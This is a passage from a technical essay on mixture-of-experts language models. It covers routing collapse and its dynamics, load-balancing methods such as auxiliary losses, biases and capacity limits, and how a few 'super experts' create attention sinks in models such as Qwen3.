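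Their formula also contains a second gradient, through the experts and the running sum, which has no such limit. The argument therefore shows only a tendency and doesn't prove that hidden states actually shrink to 32 dimensions. A redesigned router lowered perplexity from 19.02 to 18.72, but it changed several things at once. The gradient they worried about isn't purely harmful, because it is also the one that lets earlier layers adapt to a frozen router.

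Finally, one type of input may always reach the same experts. *MoEMB* (2026) examined a model with 256 experts per layer and found that changing the type of input (photo, document, video or text) altered the routing about three times as much as changing the task. Many experts serve each type, so this is sorting more than collapse. It becomes a fault if it keeps an input from reaching experts it needs, as seems to happen when vision models reason less well about mathematics problems shown as images.

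From here on, "collapse" has its original meaning, which is that a few experts receive most of the tokens or most of the gate weight.

### A threshold for equal sharing

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces the feedback loop to a single equation. (A bifurcation is a point at which a small change in some parameter changes how many resting states a system has, or which of them are stable.) Whenever the router selects one of two experts, that expert's score rises a little, and both scores constantly decay towards zero. Over many small steps, the gap $y$ between the scores follows

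$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a \tanh\!\left(\frac{y}{2T}\right) - \gamma y + b.$$

The control parameter $a$ is the strength of the reinforcement, and $\gamma$ is the rate of decay. A higher temperature $T$ makes the softmax less sensitive to score differences. The difference between the two experts' shares is $\tanh(y/2T)$. The constant $b$ is a push towards one expert, which might come from the data or the design.

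With $b = 0$, equal sharing ($y = 0$) is always a resting state. To see whether it is stable, replace $\tanh(y/2T)$ by $y/2T$, which is accurate for small gaps:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} \approx \left(\frac{a}{2T} - \gamma\right) y.$$

A small gap shrinks if $a < 2\gamma T$ and grows if $a > 2\gamma T$. Above the threshold the gap stops growing at one of two stable states, one for each possible winner. With $\gamma = T = 1$, the threshold is 2, and solving the equation gives these shares:

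| Reinforcement $a$ | Winner's share | Loser's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% |

Reinforcement only 10% above the threshold already gives one expert three times the load of the other.

For $N$ experts, equal sharing becomes unstable at $a = N\gamma T$. This threshold rises with $N$, but that may not make large layers safer. Kiselev cautions that the formula only covers small departures from equality. A very unequal split can be stable well below the threshold. With eight experts and $\gamma = T = 1$, equal sharing is stable up to $a = 8$, but solving the same equations at $a = 5$ gives a second stable state in which one expert has about 94% of the load. A layer could therefore stay balanced for a long time and still collapse after a large enough disturbance.

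The constant push $b$ matters most for arbitration because it is the only term in the model that could represent one expert being better. Reinforcement depends on whether an expert is selected, not on how well it performs. If expert 1 is already ahead and $a = 4$, it keeps the lead unless the push towards expert 2 exceeds about 1.07. Below that level, either expert can hold the lead indefinitely if it gets there first, a dependence on history called hysteresis.

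The equation leaves out the experts' own learning, which can work against collapse. Kiselev also trained two experts, each able to fit only a straight line, on a target made of two roughly straight pieces with a jump between them. With no balancing term and little or no outside bias, the router used both experts and switched between them near the jump. A strong bias towards one expert overrode this division and raised the error. So a task that one expert can't handle alone can limit that expert's dominance, but only if the bias isn't too strong.

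### What collapse and recovery depend on

*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) includes the experts' outputs in its model, so the router responds to what the experts contribute. It first considers experts that don't learn. The best the router can do is find the blend of their outputs closest to the target, and it ends up concentrating on the experts needed for that blend.

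In one of their examples, three experts output $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If the target is $(0.3, -0.5)$, the closest possible blend is $(0.3, 0)$, which uses 70% of expert 1, 30% of expert 2 and none of expert 3. Any weight on expert 3 would move the output further from the target, so its share falls towards zero. The proof requires the loss to fall, at some point, below the loss of every worse blend where the router could settle. When this condition holds, concentrating the weight on fewer experts is the correct result.

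The outcome changes if the experts learn too. In a simplified model with a single target, if the experts learn slowly, the router follows the same path at first and still concentrates. But as long as the experts learn at all, the blended output eventually reaches the target, the error disappears, and the shares stop changing before any reaches zero. This takes longer when the experts learn more slowly.

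This guarantee is weak, because a share can be positive and still negligible. If two experts start with equal shares and learn as fast as the router, with an initial error of 1 and outputs of about that size, the theorem guarantees each of them a final share of only about six in a million. A real share would probably be much larger, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. A language model also has a great many targets, and its error never reaches zero.

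Whether a neglected expert recovers depends on two signals. For an expert with a small share $x$,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1 - x)^2\,\Gamma,$$

where $\Gamma$ combines them. One is the expert's own advantage, meaning how much more a little extra weight on it would lower the loss than the same weight spread over the other experts. The other compares those others among themselves, and is positive when the experts with the most weight are the ones that the loss gives most reason to use less. The neglected expert's share grows when the sum is positive.

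The first signal is weak when it matters most, because it is itself multiplied by $x$. A softmax gives a small share a small gradient on its score, and then turns any change in that score into a small change in the share. With two experts, only this signal exists, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2x^2(1 - x)^2 \, \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the neglected expert's advantage. If $\Delta$ stays at 1, climbing back to a share of 5% takes about 42 units of time from 1%, 494 from 0.1% and 4,996 from 0.01%. An expert can therefore be clearly better than its rival and still remain almost unused for most of training. The second signal has no such extra factor, so recovery is much faster when the leading experts are doing badly compared with the other active ones.

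These equations describe a softmax in which every expert always contributes a little. Recovery can be even harder with top-k routing, because the router gets no information about how well the experts that didn't run would have done.

Xu, Deng and Zeng also tested recovery in a six-layer transformer trained without load balancing, with eight experts per layer, two of which ran for each token. They pushed one expert's average probability down to between 0.5% and 4%, then counted the training steps until it was back above 5%, stopping at 1,024. They then repeated the training but removed the difference between that expert's router gradient and a busier expert's, on the class of text where the neglected expert had been used most. This delayed recovery from 796 steps to 841 on average, clearly more than chance would explain over 16 pairs of runs. The difference in gradients evidently helps a neglected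 expert recover, but most of the recovery came from something else, since removing the difference delayed it by less than 6%.

### When concentration does no harm

Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026) report a case where reducing collapse brought no measurable benefit, in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*. They trained a network to recognize four emotions from the words, sound and body movements in recorded conversations. Its final part had seven experts, all of which ran, and a router that weighted their outputs without balancing. In a second version, information could pass between the three kinds of data before they reached the experts.

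| | Original version | With exchange of information | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of experts (3 runs each) | 1.88 | 3.25 | 0.046 |
| Accuracy (6 runs each) | 66.5% | 67.8% | 0.646 |

Among the original runs with saved routing data, the one with the most concentrated routing used 1.53 effective experts. It was also the most accurate of all six runs, at 71.6%. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz suggest that the experts hadn't learned complementary functions, so spreading the weight over more of them wouldn't have helped.

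The experiment is too small to show that collapse is harmless. Its confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.7 percentage points to a gain of 7.3. The second version changed what the experts received as well as how the router weighted them, so another effect could have cancelled out a benefit from better routing.

Unlike the effective number above, theirs measures how the router spreads its weight on a single input, averaged over inputs. A router that sent each emotion to its own specialist would score 1, the worst possible value, even though it regularly used four experts. The 1991 gates would also look collapsed by this measure, because they nearly always ended up giving one expert almost all the weight on each case. Some of the runs also collapsed in the usual sense. In the most concentrated run, two experts were the top choice for 99.1% of test inputs, and three were never the top choice.

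The contrast with Shazeer and colleagues' result makes sense if collapse hurts mainly by reducing capacity. They trained on roughly 829 million words, and a model with more usable experts could store more of that data. The emotion network had only 3,838 training examples, which one or two experts could probably learn. Kiselev saw the same effect when classifying handwritten digits. Collapse reduced accuracy when each expert had to compress an image to four numbers, but it hardly mattered with much wider experts, because one could solve the task alone.

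Concentration can even be useful. Candocia and colleagues fitted mixtures to artificial data with a known number of clusters, giving the model more experts than it needed. When nothing constrained the experts' overall weights, the routing concentrated on about as many experts as there were clusters, and the researchers could delete the rest without losing accuracy. Load-balancing penalties spread the routing out again and removed this advantage. Nobody knows how many experts a model needs for natural text, but there is no reason to expect exactly the number the designers chose, or to expect all kinds of text to be equally common. Li also points out that a model may work best with uneven loads, although the chips that run it work best with even ones.

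### Early luck and real merit

In the worked example, the router favoured expert 1 by chance, and expert 1 became better only because of that. By round 6, its error is 0.36 and expert 2's is 1.27, so sending nearly everything to expert 1 is the right choice at that point. Defenders of the arbiter view can reply that a router should favour a better expert, but that reply does not account for how expert 1 became better.

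Pavlitska and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers they trained to resist image changes designed to mislead them. One common balancing loss failed to prevent collapse, so most of this training went to a few overused experts. As a result, some of those experts resisted such changes better on their own than the complete model did with its router.

In most language models, the experts start out interchangeable, so it matters little which ones the router favors, as long as the others don't stay unused. Chance early preferences do more harm when the experts differ in ability from the start, as the separately trained specialists in *KALAVAI* do, or when they could come to differ later, because a router that has settled on one expert can keep sending tokens to it even when another is better.

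Researchers could test whether the router comes to favor an expert because of the expert's starting weights or the router's own. They would train a model twice from the same starting experts, swapping two experts' rows in the router matrix before the second run. If the same expert ends up with more tokens both times, something about its starting weights made it learn better. If the swap changes which expert gets more tokens, the router's starting weights determined the outcome.

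A second experiment would test whether a collapsed router can respond to differences in expert quality. Researchers could take a neglected expert out of the model, train it separately until it handles the dominant expert's tokens better than the dominant expert does, then put it back and resume training. An arbiter should start sending those tokens to the improved expert. A top-k router gets no feedback on experts that don't run, so it could make this change only after something else had caused the improved expert to run.

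## How load balancing stops one expert from taking most of the work

In most models, load balancing makes neglected experts run again, which interrupts the feedback loop behind routing collapse. It also saves time, because large models spread their experts over many chips, and a layer can't finish before its busiest chip does. Suppose four chips hold one expert each and 100 tokens arrive, 70 for expert 1 and 10 for each of the others. The layer takes as long as one chip needs to process 70 tokens. With an equal split, each chip would process only 25.

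### A penalty for uneven loads

The most common rule adds a second term, called the auxiliary loss, to the prediction loss. With $f_i$ for the fraction of selections that go to expert $i$ in a batch, $P_i$ for the expert's average router probability (from a softmax over all $N$ experts), and $\alpha$ for a small strength that the designers choose, the term is $\alpha$ times

$$L_{\text{bal}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i.$$

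Suppose four experts have $f = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $P = (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$. The sum is $0.42 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.46$, so the loss is $4 \times 0.46 = 1.84$. With equal sharing, the loss would be 1.

The fraction $f_i$ is a count and carries no gradient, as *MoRE* (2026) notes, so the pressure acts only through $P_i$. For a token with router probabilities $p_i$ in a batch of $T$ tokens, the chain rule gives

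$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bal}}}{\partial s_i} = \frac{N}{T}\, p_i \Big(f_i - \sum_j f_j p_j\Big).$$

For a token with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the four gradients are 0.58, -0.29, -0.14 and -0.14, each divided by $T$. Expert 1's score therefore falls and the other scores rise, even if expert 1 is the best choice for that token.

Low values of this loss don't guarantee equal loads. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that balanced routing is not its global minimum. Suppose the router picks the most probable of four experts for each token. On 70% of tokens, expert 1 has a probability of 0.26 and the others have just under 0.25 each. On the remaining tokens, expert 1 has a probability of zero, and each of the other three is narrowly the most probable equally often. Expert 1 still has 70% of the load, but its average probability is only 0.18,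 and the loss is 0.84. Uneven loads couldn't lower the loss this way if the router gave each chosen expert a much higher probability than the rest, which is probably why the rule works in practice.

It works only if $\alpha$ is well chosen. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, tried values from 0 to 0.01. Low values allowed routing collapse, while the highest kept the loads under control but noticeably worsened the model's predictions. Kiselev studied a small model with two experts and a constant push towards one of them. Weak penalties left the load close to collapse, but above a threshold the load evened out and the error also fell, because the task needed both experts.

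### Limits on tokens and on scores

A capacity limit is stricter because it caps the number of tokens an expert may process in a batch. Li and colleagues describe the usual cap as an equal share of the tokens multiplied by a capacity factor, often 2. With 100 tokens, four experts and a factor of 2, each expert may process up to 50 tokens. If the router sends 70 to expert 1, 20 overflow. The layer either reroutes those to the next-best expert or drops them, passing their hidden states to the next layer unchanged.

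This rule strictly limits each expert's load, but it considers only the number of tokens, so a token may overflow even if no other expert can handle it. It also wastes space, since the four experts in the example reserve 200 places for 100 tokens. Newer software supports dropless routing, which processes every token however uneven the loads are. Li and colleagues found that dropless routing matched or slightly outperformed routing with dropped tokens at every size they tested. Without the limit, a model relies on rules that push the loads towards equality but don't guarantee it.

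The z-loss, which many developers add as well, limits the size of the scores. It is the average over tokens of

$$\Big(\log \sum_j e^{s_j}\Big)^2.$$

The z-loss is 5.95 for scores of 2, 1, 0 and -1, and 400 for scores ten times as large. It penalizes very large scores because they make training numerically unstable, but it doesn't stop one expert from dominating. Scores of 0, -20, -20 and -20 give a penalty of practically zero, although a softmax would give expert 1 almost all the weight. Li distinguishes the z-loss from balancing, and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) calls it purely a "numerical guard".

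### Changing the selection with a bias

Wang, Gao and colleagues proposed balancing the loads without an auxiliary loss. Each expert gets a bias $b_i$, which starts at zero. The layer selects the experts with the highest values of $s_i + b_i$ but computes the gate weights from $s_i$ alone. After each batch, every bias moves by a fixed step $u$:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\text{average load} - \text{load}_i).$$

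DeepSeek adopted the method for its V3 model. According to *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026), DeepSeek measured the experts' loads over the whole batch at each training step.

Here is one update for a layer that selects two of four experts, with $u = 0.001$. The scores come from a sigmoid, so they lie between 0 and 1.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
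|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router score | 0.6200 | 0.5500 | 0.5495 | 0.3000 |
| Share of selections in the last batch | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Bias after the update | -0.001 | -0.001 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Score plus bias | 0.6190 | 0.5490 | 0.5505 | 0.3010 |

After the update, the token goes to experts 1 and 3 instead of experts 1 and 2. Expert 3's gate weight comes from its original score, so after normalization it is $0.5495 / 1.1695 \approx 0.47$. The router replaced expert 2 because that expert was already processing many other tokens. The calculation doesn't compare how well experts 2 and 3 would have processed this one.

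A single bias update changes which expert is chosen only when the scores are nearly tied, but the biases keep moving as long as the loads differ. The gap between an overloaded expert and an underloaded one can shrink by 0.002 per batch, so 500 batches can reverse any lead between sigmoid scores. Training runs last far longer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model trained on 32 trillion tokens in batches of at most 75.5 million, or over 420,000 batches. An auxiliary loss, by contrast, has a fixed strength, so an expert that the router strongly favours can keep an above-average load indefinitely.

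The rule limits how many tokens an overloaded expert gets, but the bias is the same for every token, so the expert keeps the tokens on which its scores are furthest ahead. Suppose expert 1 leads its nearest rival by 0.3 on half of its tokens and by 0.1 on the other half. If the biases then shift the comparison by 0.2 against it, expert 1 keeps the first half and loses the second.

Wang, Gao and colleagues compared the two methods on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Overload is again the fraction by which the busiest expert's load exceeds the average.

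| Model | Balancing | Perplexity | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Auxiliary loss | 9.56 | 0.72 |
| 1 billion | Bias | 9.50 | 0.04 |
| 3 billion | Auxiliary loss | 7.97 | 0.52 |
| 3 billion | Bias | 7.92 | 0.04 |

The loads became much more even and the predictions slightly better. They attribute the improvement to the absence of gradients that interfere with learning to predict text. Unlike an auxiliary loss, the bias also doesn't add a common component to the router's rows. Better balance didn't always improve predictions, though. When they made the step proportional to the imbalance, overload fell from 0.044 to 0.028, but perplexity rose from 9.50 to 9.53.

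By contrast, Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, found that biases did worse than an auxiliary loss, averaging 64.3% against 66.3% on seven tests for models of 10.3 billion parameters. Their router used a softmax, while Wang, Gao and colleagues' main experiments used a sigmoid, which may explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues found that most combinations of the two methods gave similar results with up to 512 experts, but that a strong auxiliary loss together with a bias did worse. On this evidence, the balancing method affects quality less than either of the two conflicting results suggests.

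The biases depend on earlier batches because a rule that balanced the current text exactly would let later tokens affect which experts process earlier ones. During training, a model could then use information about the tokens it is supposed to predict. Wang, Gao and colleagues calculate that in expert-choice routing, where each expert selects the tokens it processes, this leak could carry about 50 bits per token in a nine-layer model with 16 experts. Identifying one token in their vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits.

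### The span over which loads count

Whether a load is balanced depends on which tokens are counted. Suppose a batch contains equal amounts of computer code and legal text, and one expert takes all the code while another takes all the legal text. Over the whole batch, each expert has half the load, and the auxiliary loss is 1. If the loss is computed for each text separately, one expert has all the load each time, and the loss is 2, the highest possible value for two experts. To lower it to 1, the router would have to send half of the code and half of the legal text to each expert, so neither could specialize by subject.

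Small batches have a weaker version of this effect. If the router is confident, $f_i$ and $P_i$ nearly coincide, and the loss is about $N \sum_i P_i^2$. For random batches of $B$ independent tokens, its average value is

$$N \sum_i \bar{P}_i^2 + \frac{N}{B} \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(p_i),$$

where $\bar{P}_i$ is the average over all text. The first term measures imbalance. The second measures how much the routing differs from token to token, so it penalizes specialization itself. For four perfectly balanced specialists, the total is $1 + 3/B$, which is 1.75 with four tokens and 1.003 with a thousand. Tokens from the same text tend to be alike, so in practice the number of different texts in the batch may matter more than the number of tokens.

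Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, make the same point for a general class of penalties. Averaging a penalty over small batches gives a different result from computing it for the average batch, and the difference pushes the router to balance every batch separately.

According to Li, Qwen3's developers removed the shared expert and balanced the loads over the global batch so that skills needed for all text could form among the routed experts. This seems to allow the kind of common core that some studies of specialization found in Qwen3.

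The span also complicates the comparison between biases and the auxiliary loss. Wang, Gao and colleagues define the auxiliary loss over one sequence of text but update the biases after a whole batch, so their experiment changed both the method and the span. As they put more text into each computation step, the loads kept getting more even with biases but soon stopped improving with the auxiliary loss. We would expect this if the biases allow uneven loads within individual texts that cancel out over many texts. Some of the gain in perplexity could therefore come from the wider span.

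### New balancing methods from 2026

Chen, Li and colleagues' remedy for small batches is to keep a running average of each expert's router probability:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1 - \eta)\, m_i + \eta P_i.$$

Each expert's coefficient is a function of this average, and the loss is the sum of each $P_i$ times that coefficient. They recommend the coefficient $\log m_i + 1$, which comes from the entropy of the loads. Suppose that four experts have had equal loads and that $\eta = 0.1$. If a batch of only code sends everything to expert 1, that expert's average rises only from 0.25 to 0.325, so the loss does little to break up the specialization. In their reported pretraining runs, the loads were more even than with the usual auxiliary loss, and the predictions were as good or better.

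Molodtsov and colleagues divide the experts into groups, typically one per chip, and require every token to use a fixed number of experts from each group. One extra loss term discourages the router from concentrating its weight among the selected experts, which should spread the work over the groups. Another encourages it to put most of its weight on a few experts, which should make the experts within each group more specialized. Their model with 7 billion parameters had 5.6% lower perplexity than OLMoE-7B and 40% better balance. However, the two terms have nearly opposite effects, because one penalizes the sum of squared weights over the selected experts and the other rewards the same kind of sum over all experts. The result therefore depends heavily on the strength the designers give each term.

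Teng and colleagues argue that equal traffic doesn't make experts equally competent. Their method keeps the auxiliary loss and adds a term based on the experts' errors. For each token, it multiplies the prediction loss by the selected expert's gate weight and by the size of the expert's output, then adds the result to that expert's running total. Experts with high totals count for more in training. This raised the average test score from 66.3% to 67.7% at 10.3 billion parameters. When Teng and colleagues forced tokens to go to middle-ranked experts, the damage was 4.3% smaller than in the standard model.

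This comes closer to considering merit than ordinary balancing does, but it improves weak experts instead of sending their tokens elsewhere. It's also doubtful that the focus on weak experts causes the gain. A setting called $\eta$ determines how strongly the method favours experts with high totals. At its lowest value, 0.0001, a total of 10 would raise an expert's weight by only about 0.1%, so all the experts count almost equally unless the totals are very large. Yet the smaller model scored 54.9% at that setting, compared with 54.0% for the standard version and 55.2% for the best setting. Most of the benefit may come from giving extra weight to tokens that produce large outputs. The totals also grow with the number of tokens an expert receives, so an expert can have a high total without being weak.

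### What recent models do

Several reports from 2026 combine biases, which balance the loads over a batch, with a weak auxiliary loss within each text:

| Report | Bias step | Strength of the loss within each text | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 0.001 | 0.0001 | Lookup table in the first three layers |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | 0.001 | 0.0001 | Separate biases for text and images |
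| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 0.001, then lower | 0.0005 | No shared expert |
| *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* | – | 0.001 | z-loss with strength 0.0001 |

DeepSeek uses the balancing loss within each text only to prevent extreme imbalance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a reason for making it stronger, which is to keep the loads even on data unlike the training mix. Balancing over a wide span doesn't ensure this. If one expert handles all the code, its load is average on the training mix but far above average when every user is writing software.

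Beam's developers also found that routing could become unstable late in training. They suspected that fixed steps were too large once the loads had settled, and reported that shrinking them made routing much more stable. DeepSeek's developers traced sudden jumps in the loss to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which routing seemed to make worse. Part of their solution was to select experts with an older copy of the model's parameters for a while after each jump. They report that this didn't harm the finished model, so the selection evidently doesn't have to follow every recent change in the experts.

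DeepSeek-V4 chooses experts in its first three layers with a lookup table of the kind that Roller and colleagues tested, so those layers have no learned selection to balance. The larger version has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters, and its use of the table suggests that fixed sorting is good enough for the early layers of a very large model. DeepSeek kept a learned router in the other 58 layers, so this is little evidence of whether fixed sorting would work there.

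*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that processes text and images. Balancing all tokens together could hide an imbalance, because an expert that received only images might still have an average total load. The developers therefore gave each expert two biases, one for text tokens and one for image tokens, and updated them separately. This pushes every expert towards an equal share of the text tokens and an equal share of the image tokens, which makes it harder for an expert to handle only images. It might also reduce the routing distraction that Xu and colleagues found when they gave models mathematics problems as pictures, although nobody seems to have tested that.

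### Load balancing as a congestion game

In a congestion game, each player chooses a resource, such as a road, and the resource becomes less attractive as more players use it. Mouzouni (2026), in *Congestion or Temperature?*, models tokens as players and experts as resources. Expert $i$ has a quality $q_i$ and a share $\mu_i$ of the tokens, and its appeal is $q_i - \gamma \mu_i$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the congestion. The game settles where

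$$\mu_i \propto e^{(q_i - \gamma \mu_i)/\lambda},$$

and $\lambda$ is a temperature that determines how strongly tokens respond to differences in appeal.

Congestion, unlike a quota, lets a better expert keep a larger share. With two experts of quality 1 and 0 and $\lambda = 1$, the better one gets 73% of the tokens without congestion and 58% with $\gamma = 4$. For $M$ experts, Mouzouni proves that no expert's share can exceed $1/M$ by more than the spread in quality divided by $\gamma$.

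An early version of the paper, from April 2026, reported that the balancing pressure in OLMoE-1B-7B first increased and later decreased. Fitted to the model's saved training stages, $\gamma$ appeared to rise from 14 to between 36 and 39, then fall from 27 to 9. This would have suggested that the router first distributed work more evenly and later prioritized quality. Mouzouni withdrew the result in November 2026. The method had divided the router scores by their average size, so adding the same number to every score changed the estimate of $\gamma$, even though it doesn't change the routing. At one stage of training, adding 0, 0.5 or 1 to all the scores gave $\gamma$ values of 31.5, 76.0 and 46.8.

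In the corrected analysis, Mouzouni fitted $\gamma$ and the temperature together for 16 layers at each of 14 stages, and the best value of $\gamma$ was zero in 223 of the 224 cases. The router could still be under balancing pressure, because when loads are nearly equal, congestion has almost the same effect as raising the temperature to $\lambda + \gamma/M$. In the example with two experts, $\gamma = 4$ gives the better one 58.3% of the tokens, and so does a temperature of 3 with no congestion. Load measurements therefore can't distinguish congestion from a higher temperature. The analysis also uses the router's own average scores to measure quality, so it wouldn't detect any pressure that had already changed those scores.

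Balance barely changed during training. At every stage, the busiest expert had 4.0 to 4.4 times the average load. Since OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts on each token, the busiest expert ran on at least half of the tokens. Mouzouni used only 50 short texts, and the loads may be more even on the training data. But OLMoE's developers trained it with the usual auxiliary loss, and one expert still handled a very large share of this sample.

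### A quota or part of the router's judgment

Load balancing can be called a quota because its target is equal shares, whatever the experts can do. Chen, Li and colleagues require their penalty to be symmetric, so swapping the loads of the best and worst experts leaves it unchanged. Designers choose the target in advance, partly to suit the hardware. However, Li notes that engineers can duplicate busy experts or move them between chips without changing which experts the router selects. A model could therefore do without the quota to the extent that hardware is the reason for equal loads.

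Pushing the router towards equal use of the experts can also hinder learning. When Candocia and colleagues did this in experiments with artificial data, training succeeded less often, even when all the clusters were equally common.

Early in training, however, most experts are interchangeable, so dividing tokens equally doesn't divert them from a better expert. The experts then develop under the load-balancing rule, and the router learns which tokens to send to each. By the end of training, the router's own scores may produce an even load, in which case the rule has shaped those scores and no longer overrides them.

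If a model balances load with biases, researchers could test whether its router has learned to balance the load without them, because each expert's bias is stored as a separate number. They could set all the biases in the finished model to zero and count how many selections change. If the loads stayed nearly equal, the router would have learned to balance them. If a few experts received most of the tokens, the biases would still have been overriding the router's scores when training ended. Any change in perplexity would be harder to interpret, since the experts have adapted to the tokens that the biases sent them. This test isn't possible with an auxiliary loss, because the loss changes the router matrix itself and its effect can't be separated from the rest of the training.

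Even if the router has learned the balancing rule, the model's designers set the target. I think "quota" is the right word for the limit on an expert's total load, particularly with biases, which keep changing until the loads are equal. The router's scores still influence which tokens each expert receives, and if anything in the layer counts as arbitration, it is that selection.

None of these rules limits an expert's share of the work on a single token. Suppose a layer runs one of four experts per token with a gate weight of 1, and each expert gets a quarter of the tokens. The load is perfectly balanced, but each token's routed output comes from a single expert. A bias doesn't reduce an expert's gate weight once the layer has selected it. Even DeepSeek's loss within each text averages over all the tokens in that text, so one expert can still have nearly all the gate weight on any one of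 them.

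## Whether a routing layer can limit one expert's influence

Load balancing evens out how often experts run. When an expert runs, its effect on the hidden state depends on its gate weight and the size of its output, and an ordinary layer does not limit that size.

### Load, gate weight and contribution

An expert's contribution to a token is its output multiplied by its gate weight, so its size is $g_i \|E_i(h)\|$. In the earlier example, experts 1 and 2 have gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and outputs of $(0.5, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Their contributions have sizes of 0.37 and 0.38, so expert 2 contributes slightly more even though its gate weight is only about a quarter of the total.

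The gap can be far wider. Take a layer that runs 8 of 128 experts with a perfectly even load, and suppose that one of the eight produces an unusually large output (the numbers are invented):

| | Unusual expert | Each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Gate weight | 0.05 | 0.136 |
| Output size | 400 | 2 |
| Size of contribution | 20 | 0.27 |

The unusual expert has an average load and the lowest gate weight of the eight, yet it contributes about ten times as much as the other seven could together.

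*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on StepFun's model with 196 billion parameters, describes the reverse case, in which experts keep receiving a normal share of tokens while their outputs shrink towards zero. One cause it identifies is a shared expert whose output is too large relative to those of the routed experts. The router's statistics look normal in such cases, so the paper recommends monitoring the experts' outputs as well.

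Researchers who shrink models by deleting experts need to know which ones matter. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) rank experts by the average size of their contribution over the tokens they receive. *UMoE* (2026) uses the same measure because it separates what an expert adds per use from how often it runs. Load did about as well as this measure in *UMoE*, and *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) also found it effective. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) reports that experts' loads remain very uneven in practice despite load balancing, which may be one reason load works well. But a measure that works well for deleting half of a model's experts can still miss a few exceptional ones.

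The size of an expert's contribution isn't the same as its influence, because later layers may amplify a small contribution or barely respond to a large one. *RAZOR* (2026) points out that when an expert is deleted, the next-ranked expert takes its place and the remaining experts' gate weights change, so the size of the deleted expert's output alone doesn't give the effect of deleting it.

One way to measure influence directly is to compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after removing or replacing the expert's output. With $p(v)$ for the original probability of token $v$ and $p'(v)$ for the new one,

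$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_v |p(v) - p'(v)|.$$

An expert's influence is 0 if removing it changes nothing and 1 if removing it moves all the probability to other tokens. In the experiment on geometric routing, removing one expert cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%, so the expert's influence on that token was at least 0.117.

### Three experts out of 6,144

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a few experts can have a very large effect. The study recorded the largest number in each expert's output. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three experts reached 744, 540 and 430. The next highest value was 63.5, and 99.5% of the experts stayed below about 7.3. These "super experts" are in layers 1, 2 and 3, one in each. The same three stood out on English, Chinese, mathematics and code, and in the base model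 before its later training.

Su and colleagues then skipped the super experts whenever the router selected them. For comparison, they skipped the same number of randomly chosen experts. The mathematics test below is Math-500 for the first two models and GSM8K, a set of school problems, for the others.

| Model | Super experts | Perplexity: original | Without them | Random removal | Mathematics: original | Without them | Random removal |
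|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.71 | 88.0 | 1.4 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 | 5.18 | 3.35 | 97.6 | 4.0 | 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 | 10.75 | 6.31 | 37.8 | 9.8 | 37.4 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 | 6.23 | 3.86 | 57.3 | 24.3 | 58.2 |

On nearly every Math-500 problem, the damaged reasoning models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Short answers suffered less. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen3 fell only from 79.5% to 76.1% on a set of easy science questions, but it lost over 47 points on GSM8K. DeepSeek-R1 lost its ability to solve problems even though its perplexity rose by only about half, so average loss can badly understate this kind of damage.

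Five of DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts are shared experts, which run on every token. A random draw of ten would contain almost only routed experts, so the comparison is less fair for this model than for Qwen3, which has no shared experts. Limits on routed experts also would not affect the five shared ones.

### Why the model needs them

Each attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer) divides its attention among the current token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1. A head with nothing useful to retrieve must still assign all of its attention, so many models learn to assign it to one token that passes on almost no information, usually the first in the text. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

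In Qwen3, the super experts create the sink in several steps:

1. The routers in layers 1, 2 and 3 give their super expert an exceptionally high score on the first token. On other tokens, the scores are spread more evenly over the experts.
2. Each super expert adds a huge number to the first token's hidden state. All three add mainly to the same entry, number 940 of 2,048, and the running sum carries the result to later layers.
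3. Every later layer rescales the hidden state before using it. Because one entry is so large, rescaling makes all the others tiny, which leaves the token with little information to pass on.
4. The token still matches what the attention heads respond to, so they put most of their attention on it and retrieve almost nothing.

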